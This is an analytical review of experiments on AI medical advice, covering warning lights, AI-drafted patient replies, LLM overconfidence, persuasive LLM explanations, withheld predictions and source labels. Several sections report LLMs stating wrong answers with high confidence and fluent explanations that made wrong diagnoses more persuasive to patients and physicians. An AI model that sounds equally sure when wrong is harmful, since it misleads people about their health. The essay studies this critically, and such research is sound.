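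The distinction matters when errors are rarer. Suppose ChatGPT were wrong in one case out of ten. A light that raises scores by 15 points on wrong advice and does not change them on right advice would raise the average score by 1.5 points. A light that raises scores by 20 points on wrong advice but lowers them by 5 on right advice would lower the average by 2.5. Both examples are compatible with the single average in the abstract, so the trial shows that the light helps when half the advice is wrong, but not that it would help in a clinic. The light might do better than in either example if physicians who saw green or orange accepted correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

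Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the light to flag. One of the three models that rated the recommendations, GPT-5.1, shares its name with the ChatGPT version that supplied the advice. A model that can solve a case may readily detect an error that the researchers added to the answer. It is less likely to detect a mistake that it would make itself, and the other two models may share some of its mistakes. The light could then be orange or green for the errors that physicians most need to be warned about.

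The citations in the CORA experiment illustrate this risk. They were a useful signal on the whole, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. When CORA was right and a physician was initially wrong, the physician adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they judged that a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. But when CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they judged that a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they did not.

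Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive might have judged its sources more generously. They were told to judge the sources separately from the answer, but that may not have been easy. The results, though based on small numbers, suggest that a signal can improve decisions on average and still make particular errors harder to reject.

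A warning light marks which recommendations are wrong, which would help physicians whether they had trusted ChatGPT too much or had simply found its mistakes plausible. Its success therefore would not show that trust in computers was the original problem. A red light beside a colleague's opinion would probably make doctors question that as well.

### Errors in drafts to patients

Physicians in both of these trials had to make their own diagnosis. Many now also have LLMs draft replies to patients' messages, and only need to approve the drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors.

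Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they indicated diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment. The vaccination advice could lead to a commission error, and the replies about the clot and the child could lead to omission errors.

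PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty replies. At least 13 doctors missed each one, 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited.

Some doctors edited a faulty reply but still sent the error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to adequately address each error. Since seven to nine sent the draft unedited, between four and eight must have changed something else or corrected the error inadequately. A hospital that counted edits to check whether doctors were reading the drafts would count these replies as successes.

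Ninety per cent of the doctors said they trusted the system's performance, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound replies may have made the doctors less vigilant about the other four. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because no group saw a different proportion of errors. With only 20 doctors, the miss rates are also imprecise. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the true rate could be from about 40% to 85%.

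The experiment also had no group that wrote its own replies. Even without a draft, some doctors might have given outdated vaccination advice or missed the signs of a clot, though few would have misspelled the medicine in the same way. The draft was therefore probably responsible for more of the harm from some of the four errors than from others, and the overall miss rate combines all four.

Researchers could easily add a comparison with human advice to this study, because a nurse or junior doctor can also draft replies for a doctor to approve. They could give doctors the same 18 drafts and attribute them to either an AI or a nurse. Doctors might well approve the nurse's mistakes as readily, since sending a draft takes less effort than correcting it. But they might also know which nurses tend to miss urgent symptoms and read those nurses' drafts more carefully. Attributing the drafts to an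 unfamiliar nurse would let researchers test whether doctors trust computers more than people, but it would leave out this knowledge, which may be one of the main protections of human advice.

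## Wrong answers with a fluent explanation

A doctor decides how much to rely on an LLM's draft or diagnosis partly from its wording. An unsure nurse may hesitate, but an LLM tends to write the same orderly prose whether it is right or wrong. If readers take good prose as a sign of knowledge, an LLM could do more harm than an equally flawed person, even if nobody trusts computers more than people.

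### How confidence reaches the reader

An adviser can express confidence with a number, such as an 87% chance of melanoma, or with confident wording, such as "this is clearly harmless". A plausible reason also makes an answer seem likely, even when the adviser doesn't say how likely it is.

Numbers are the easiest of these to check. Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

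calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|

If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 30 percentage points. But a low calibration error does not guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To help a user catch mistakes, a model's confidence has to be lower on the answers it gets wrong.

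Several models tested in 2026 were overconfident or stated confidence levels that were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) examined three families of open models that answer questions about medical images. All of them were more confident than accurate, and the larger models were no better. The gap was wider on open-ended questions than on those with fixed choices such as yes or no, and questions in a clinic rarely come with a list of answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested ways to improve the confidence levels stated by two small models. It reports that these levels did not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

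*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 medical questions. One test removed the correct option from the list, so the best response was to decline to answer. The models varied widely in how well they did this, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. That variation suggests the fault is not inevitable, and the strongest commercial models may do better than small or open ones.

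Wording is a poorer guide to accuracy than a number. An LLM writes by choosing likely next words, and it can phrase a false statement as easily and as well as a true one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Orson Xu, a biomedical informatics researcher, who warns that "the fluency of the answer can hide the uncertainty underneath it".

### The same diagnosis with four kinds of explanation

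*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, describes two experiments on what an explanation adds to an AI's diagnosis. In the first, 623 people with no medical background looked at 12 photographs of skin lesions and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An AI gave its own answer for each photograph, and for every participant it was right on ten and wrong on two.

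The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI's advice. The first gave only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The second added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, the third showed similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth had an LLM explain the prediction in words. About half the participants answered each question before they saw the AI's advice and again afterwards, so their first answers serve as a baseline. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points. The last column applies the net-effect formula from the first section, with an error rate of 2 in 12.

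| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Every participant knew that the advice came from an AI, so a preference for computers over people cannot explain why participants lost 6.5 points more from wrong predictions with an LLM explanation than without one. Predictions without an explanation came with a stated confidence, and people still lost 14.6 points when those predictions were wrong, so stating the confidence offered limited protection.

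A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then told GPT-4V, an OpenAI LLM that could read images, to explain it. Their prompt told GPT-4V to list only features it was certain of and not to decline, so it gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis in the same way as for a right one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident, so an LLM free to express doubt might have misled fewer people.

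The explanations seldom described features that were absent, and more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the image model misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the participants had just learned to look for it in a tutorial on the standard melanoma checklist, which GPT-4V had also been instructed to follow. A reader who checked the explanation against the photograph might well have found it accurate and accepted the wrong diagnosis for that reason.

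Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from an LLM's explanation than from a heat map or similar images. Good prose seems to have persuaded them even when it contained little useful information. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

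Zewe also reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when an LLM had helped them. Overall confidence rose by about 1.9 points whether people saw LLM explanations or only the prediction, so a general rise in confidence does not explain this. But when the AI was wrong, LLM explanations weakened the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy, which made their own doubt a less useful warning.

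These results are less certain than they look in the table. The before-and-after figures come from roughly 80 people for each kind of advice, and each person saw only two wrong predictions. The gain and the loss were both larger with LLM explanations than with the bare prediction, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 for the gain, p = 0.11 for the loss). The distance between gain and loss was significantly greater with LLM explanations, by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). This is fair evidence that the explanations made people follow the AI more, but the experiment was too small to measure precisely how much they helped and how much they harmed.

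### Error rates and severity

Taking the averages at face value, LLM explanations are better than the bare prediction until the AI is wrong so often that their larger loss outweighs their larger gain. The two are equal when

(1 − *e*) × (13.4 − 8.6) = *e* × (21.1 − 14.6)

which gives *e* = 4.8/11.3, or about 42%. By then both kinds of advice lower accuracy by about 1.3 points. The LLM version stops being helpful at an error rate of 39% and the bare prediction at 37%, so there is no error rate at which the bare prediction is better than both the LLM's explanation and no advice at all.

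If each loss counts three times as much as each gain, the LLM version becomes worse than the bare prediction at an error rate of about 20% instead of 42%. But the LLM version stops being helpful at 17% and the bare prediction at 16%, so people would again do better to ignore both. As the first section explained, extra influence makes helpful advice worse only if it raises the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. LLM explanations raised the gain by 56% and the loss by 45%.

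That calculation weights every loss equally, but a missed melanoma may delay cancer treatment, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary doctor's visit. Across all four kinds of advice, AI assistance raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on moles but only 0.5 on melanomas (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.3). People therefore had fewer false alarms, with no clear change in how many melanomas they recognised.

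That average could hide a worse result for LLM explanations in particular. Suppose their extra gains were mostly avoided false alarms and their extra losses were mostly missed melanomas. At the experiment's error rate of one in six, the bare prediction would be better if each extra loss counted about four times as much as each extra gain, and many doctors would give a missed melanoma more weight than that.

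### Physicians who had little to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task, in which they saw 12 images of skin conditions, without a patient history or examination, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most images showed one of four diseases that doctors diagnose less accurately on dark skin, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. Without AI, the physicians listed the correct disease first 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points, although about a fifth of the AI's predictions were wrong.

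Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. This doesn't show that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, although Xu and colleagues call them "resilient" and Zewe reports that clinicians caught the errors. The physicians started with only 11.5% of answers correct, so their accuracy could not fall by more than 11.5 points. Their starting accuracy may have been even lower on the images that the AI also got wrong. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. To show resistance, the researchers would need to count how often the physicians wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis.

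The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that the share who were "deferential" was about 7 percentage points higher, after adjustment for other differences. Participants counted as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. This definition includes people who are bad at the task as well as people who defer. A physician with an 11.5% chance of correctly diagnosing each of two images would miss both 78% of the time without any advice, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Weaker participants may well be easier to mislead, but they would be more likely to meet this definition even if they were no easier to mislead.

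LLM explanations helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. Other research suggests that explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

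The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with LLM explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and therefore thought harder. However, the reported p-value implies that the 0.49 correlation was calculated from about 26 data points, probably one for each physician. If so, it shows that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, not that each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt.

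### Seeing the AI's answer first

Several of the experiments described earlier made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have protected them. Xu and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants answer first and then revise their answer with the AI's advice on the screen. The other half saw the advice from the start and reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared.

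Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first ended 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who answered first ended 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0). These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so seeing the AI first could have increased both the gains from right predictions and the losses from wrong ones. The share of deferential participants was higher when they saw the AI first, by 8.4 points among lay people and 19 points among physicians with LLM explanations. Neither increase was statistically significant, and with 153 physicians spread over eight groups, 19 points amounts to about four people.

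Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first, and Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The data are weaker than these descriptions suggest. Answering first may still be a sensible precaution, because it did not measurably reduce accuracy and there are good reasons to expect anchoring, but this experiment does not establish that it prevents errors.

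Participants who answered first could see the AI's advice when they made their final decision. Those who saw the advice first made theirs after it was gone, which gave them a chance to think again without it. Most clinical software does not offer that chance, so the experiment may understate the danger of showing a diagnosis before the doctor has examined the patient.

### Withholding the wrong answers

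If a program cannot explain its answers without making the wrong ones persuasive, it could withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. This should remove the harm from bad advice if doctors who receive no prediction decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

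The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The patients' details came from 45 real hospital cases. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each condition, the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment. An AI scored how likely each condition was, from 0 to 100.

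Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Of these clinicians, 125 saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. For the other 134, the researchers replaced the scores they knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". Before starting the AI cases, this group had to confirm that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers hid the score or, in the group that saw every score, would have hidden it.

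| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 12 points from a baseline of 62%. Their accuracy had far more room to fall than that of Xu's physicians, which is another reason to doubt that the physicians in the skin experiment were as resilient as their results suggest.

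Hiding the wrong scores recovered 5 of the 12 points. Unnecessary treatment fell almost to its original level, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one. Hiding the scores would not have helped a hospital most worried about missed treatments.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The medical students in Lyell's study may have made a similar inference when the prescribing software gave no alert. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn the clinicians' attention to the other conditions. A patient with a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia might seem to have only heart failure.

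Neither explanation fully fits the results. Clinicians who took a missing score to mean "no disease" should have given fewer treatments, including unnecessary ones, but unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. They seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, rather than just more reluctant to treat. Tiredness may have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. But the estimates of unnecessary treatment are very imprecise (the interval for withheld scores runs from 19% to 68%), so the experiment could have missed a decrease.

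Experience with decision-support software may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, failures to treat were 2 points more common with hidden scores than without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare these groups.

A real system would probably do worse than the researchers at choosing what to hide. They knew each patient's diagnosis and could withhold every wrong score, whereas a program has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty. If a model is no less confident when it is wrong, as *Just how sure are you?* found for difficult questions, the program will show many of its mistakes and hide much of its good advice. The colour-coded light that Qazi and colleagues tested hides no good advice, because the recommendation stays visible, but it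 too depends on a useful estimate of confidence.

### Confident people

A confident manner also makes human advisers persuasive. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to evaluate two financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. People preferred the one whose estimates were more extreme than their accuracy justified, which the researchers attributed to a "confidence heuristic". In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues found that a confident witness lost more credibility than a hesitant one after making an error. Confidence therefore helps an adviser most when the audience cannot see the mistakes, as is often the case for patients and doctors.

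In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice that included supporting findings about as often when it came from Dr. Johnson as when it came from CHEST-AI. A plausible explanation seems to mislead doctors even when it comes from a person. But nobody has shown that lay people would accept a dermatologist's mistaken explanation as readily as GPT-4V's.

Human colleagues may differ from LLMs in how often they sound sure when they are wrong. The doctors in the X-ray experiment were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, and a doctor who shared that doubt would give a colleague a useful warning. In the skin experiment, however, physicians working without AI showed almost no relationship between confidence and accuracy, so a patient would have gained little by choosing the most confident one.

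The figures for lay people allow a rough estimate of how much honest hesitation could help. A hypothetical human adviser might be wrong as often as the LLM, on 2 cases in 12, and as persuasive when right, but hesitate when wrong and so mislead people only as much as the bare prediction did. This adviser would raise accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 7.7 for the LLM. If each loss counts three times as much as each gain, the net benefit would be 3.9 points for the human and 0.6 for the LLM. The LLM would be more harmful despite having the same error rate, because it sounded equally sure of every answer.

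## Patients reading answers from doctors and chatbots

The lay people in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues knew that an AI was advising them, but a patient who looks up a symptom online may not know whether the answer came from a doctor, a chatbot, or a doctor who pasted in a chatbot's text. The patient has little to judge the answer by except its wording and the name attached to it. Experiments that vary these separately have found that a chatbot's wording and a chatbot's name have opposite effects on how readers judge an answer.

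### Answers without an author

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) reports three experiments with about 100 lay people each. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients' questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers used the grades to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Each participant read ten answers, drawn at random from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

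In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of answer, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers without learning who wrote them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Only the difference between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was significant.

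Trust in computers cannot explain these ratings, because the participants did not know which answers came from one. Something in the text must have appealed to them, and they found the AI's answers easier to understand. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or readability score, and concluded that the language did not affect the results. But a readability score is calculated from the length of words and sentences, so it does not reflect misspellings or muddled phrasing. One HealthTap doctor's answer to an American football player who wanted to tape his fingers was full of typing errors, but it included a useful warning about cutting off the circulation. GPT-3's answer was tidy but omitted the warning.

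Another patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about lungs could easily mistake that for a careful answer.

### Were the answers equally flawed?

The experiment does not compare equally flawed advice, because the researchers selected the AI's low-accuracy answers for their poor grades but did not sort the doctors' answers this way.

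The term "low accuracy" also covers answers that may have contained no mistake. The physicians marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or "maybe", meaning that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. Three marks of "maybe" and one of "accurate" were enough to class an answer as low accuracy. According to an abstract on MIT Media Lab's project page, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, people showed a strong tendency to follow "potentially harmful medical advice", but some of that advice may have been harmless.

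The physicians who graded the answers also knew that an AI had written them, which seems to have made them stricter. In a further test, three of them graded the doctors' answers as well, and six other physicians graded both kinds without knowing the source. The table shows the average accuracy score out of nine.

| | Doctors' answers | AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graders who knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
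| Graders who did not | 8.24 | 8.11 |

The two groups of graders gave doctors almost the same score, so the second group was not simply more lenient. The AI's unlabeled answers scored about as high for accuracy as the doctors' answers.

This casts doubt on how the answers were sorted. An answer counted as low accuracy if it lost three or more points. The mean and standard deviation of the blind scores imply that at most 17% of the AI's answers lost that many, however the scores were distributed. The original graders put 44% in that group, but there were four of them rather than three, so each answer had more chances to lose points. Many of the "low-accuracy" answers would probably have passed if the physicians had not known that a computer wrote them.

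The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay people cannot tell a chatbot's answers from a doctor's, and weaker evidence that they accept bad answers. It does not show that a chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot than a doctor's.

This version of GPT-3 also predates ChatGPT. Each participant read a single reply to somebody else's question, whereas a chatbot's user can ask follow-up questions. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models, which they describe as more accurate but still capable of inventing facts. A more accurate model would give fewer bad answers, but lay people might find its remaining mistakes just as hard to recognise, or harder if the text around them is better.

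### The same text under another name

In the third experiment, 100 people rated the same answers after reading that all of them came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, regardless of the answers' true source. The table shows the average ratings out of five for the "doctor" and "AI" labels, along with the unlabelled ratings from the second experiment.

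| Text | Trust: no label | Trust: "doctor" | Trust: "AI" | Would follow: no label | Would follow: "doctor" | Would follow: "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 3.85 | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.85 | 3.73 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.14 | 3.93 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 3.85 | 3.69 | 3.69 |

The last row bears most directly on whether people follow a computer's mistakes more readily. People were equally willing to follow answers of doubtful accuracy whether they thought the answers came from a doctor or an AI. But only about 33 people saw each label, and each rated about three such answers, so a difference of about 0.3 points in either direction is still possible.

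People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers 0.45 points less when they thought the answers came from an AI rather than a doctor, the only significant difference between those two labels. If this pattern is real, the AI label reduces the benefit people get from good advice without protecting them from bad advice. But the researchers did not test whether the label's effect differed between good and bad answers, and with so few participants the pattern could easily be due to chance.

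A much larger study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), found a clearer effect of the label. Its 2,280 participants read four conversations in which a patient asked about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a physician edited them and checked their accuracy. Everyone read the same replies, but some thought they came from a physician, some from an AI, and some from both together.

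Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a physician. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 people from the UK, they were also less willing to follow it (*d* of at least 0.31). At a *d* of 0.31, a random person who saw the physician label would be more willing to follow the advice than a random person who saw the AI label about 59% of the time. The label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand.

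All the advice in this study was correct, so being less willing to follow it was a disadvantage. If people are as reluctant to follow a chatbot's wrong advice as they were to follow its correct advice, each of its mistakes will do less harm than the same mistake by a doctor, but Reis and colleagues did not test wrong advice. In the second experiment, they also excluded about one in ten of those who finished because they could not remember the source at the end. The label may matter less to patients who pay less attention to it.

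*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a similar preference among 1,502 American adults, who read advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of five, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should take the nurse's advice, but only by about 0.15 points on a four-point scale.

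Whether the advice matched common sense made a larger difference, 0.28 points. For a patient with chest discomfort, the expected advice was to go to the emergency room, while the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The researchers describe the surprising advice as accurate, yet people were less inclined to think the patient should follow it, whether it came from a nurse or an AI. Common sense may protect patients from a strange mistake, such as an absurd dose, but not from one that matches what they expected to hear.

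### When the reader knows the source

The label and the text can have opposite effects because readers infer different things from them. An orderly answer suggests that a competent person wrote it. The word "AI" may suggest that nobody has considered the patient as an individual, which Reis and colleagues offer as one explanation for their results. Professionals seem to respond similarly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not tell whether an AI or an expert had written psychological advice, but they gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. The ratings may partly explain the beliefs, since a clinician who liked an answer might have guessed that an expert wrote it.

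When readers know the true source, the two effects may roughly cancel out. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, correctly labelled doctors' answers received an average trust rating of 4.15. Correctly labelled AI answers received 4.10 if their accuracy was high and 3.93 if it was low. On these figures, a patient who knows who is answering would trust a chatbot about as much as a doctor on a website, or slightly less.

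People who use chatbots may trust them more than these experiments suggest. The experiments assigned a source to everyone, including people who would never ask an AI about their health. In Landrum and colleagues' sample, 29% had never used generative AI. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors and more confident in managing their own health also rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not extend to ChatGPT. If such people are more likely to consult an AI instead of a doctor, the average preference for human advice is a poor guide to their preferences.

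A patient may also read a chatbot's words under a doctor's name. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, this would happen whenever a doctor approved an AI draft, even one with errors. In the table, accurate AI text labeled "doctor" received the highest trust. Doctors may be reluctant to mention that AI helped write a reply. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if they were described as using AI, even for administrative work, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

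### Ratings and behaviour

Nearly all these results are ratings of advice to an imaginary patient, and ratings can predict behaviour poorly, as they did with Gaube's radiologists. Reis and colleagues measured one behaviour, whether people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The label made no clear difference, with 19.3% saving the link to the physicians' service and 18.5% the link to the AI. But saving a link shows interest in the service, and many who do so may never act on its advice.

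*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) measured whether advice changed people's beliefs. 300 Americans rated how sure they were that ten health statements were true or false. They then saw a verdict from what they thought was an AI fact-checker and could change their ratings. The verdict was wrong for half of the statements. Even when it came with no explanation, more than half of the people moved towards it, and receiving a verdict often mattered more than the kind of explanation. The participants believed an AI was advising them, so any aversion to AI did not stop the advice from influencing them.

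Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied spoken advice. Eighty-one people read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A simulated AI then recommended a diagnosis aloud, and they chose again. The AI agreed with them in four cases and contradicted them in the other four, whether or not they were right. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where it contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed.

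The researchers did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the study cannot show how many of these changes were for the worse. However, the AI contradicted people at random, and whenever it contradicted someone who was right, it recommended a wrong diagnosis. If participants were initially right 60% of the time, at least about 60% of the contradictions would have been wrong.

Participants' confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, but fell by only 0.09 on average when it contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This AI's agreement carried no information, so it gave participants no good reason to become more confident, as a good adviser's agreement would have. In real use, an AI that shares a patient's mistake could make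 the patient surer that a serious symptom is harmless.

The AI spoke in a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, for half of the cases and in a flat, mechanical voice for the other half. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but it had no significant effect on their decisions. The estimated effect on changes of diagnosis is too imprecise to rule out a large one, because people almost never changed their minds when the AI agreed with them. The hesitations did not mark doubtful advice, so they didn't help listeners spot mistakes. Neither this study nor the fact-checking experiment included a human adviser.

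### Correct advice that people did not use

Research on overreliance focuses on people who accept wrong answers, but patients can also be harmed by failing to use right ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

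The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the LLMs.

| | LLMs alone | People using LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

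The abstract describes the people using LLMs as no better than the control group at naming relevant conditions or choosing a course of action. This is right for the course of action, where no model made a significant difference, but too generous to the LLMs for naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which implies a rate of up to about 48% in that group. However, a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition, and an internet search may have given people more names to write down. The choice of what to do is closer to actual harm, and the LLMs had no detectable effect on it.

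In conversations with users, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when they received the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

People then failed to use much of what the models told them. On average, about 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers did, so at least half of the relevant suggestions were lost. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The participants' own lists were barely more accurate, at 39%. They seem to have had little idea which suggestions to keep, so they did not necessarily drop the relevant ones out of stubbornness or distrust.

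Some of the models' advice was also wrong or inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One received correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The models alone recommended the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so even someone who followed their advice perfectly would often have made the wrong choice.

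These results make it harder to say when a doctor and an LLM are equally flawed. The LLMs failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time when given the full description, but about 31% of the time in conversation. A doctor and an LLM with the same score on written cases could therefore have very different error rates with patients, depending on how well each draws out the missing details. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how the LLMs would do with real people.

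If people ignore or misunderstand much of a chatbot's correct advice, the gain from it (*G*) is small, and even a few harmful errors can outweigh it. A chatbot could then do more harm overall than an equally accurate nurse, even if patients trusted it no more than the nurse. The trial cannot test this because no participant spoke to a nurse. All three LLMs have also since been superseded. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher exam scores would not show that they do.

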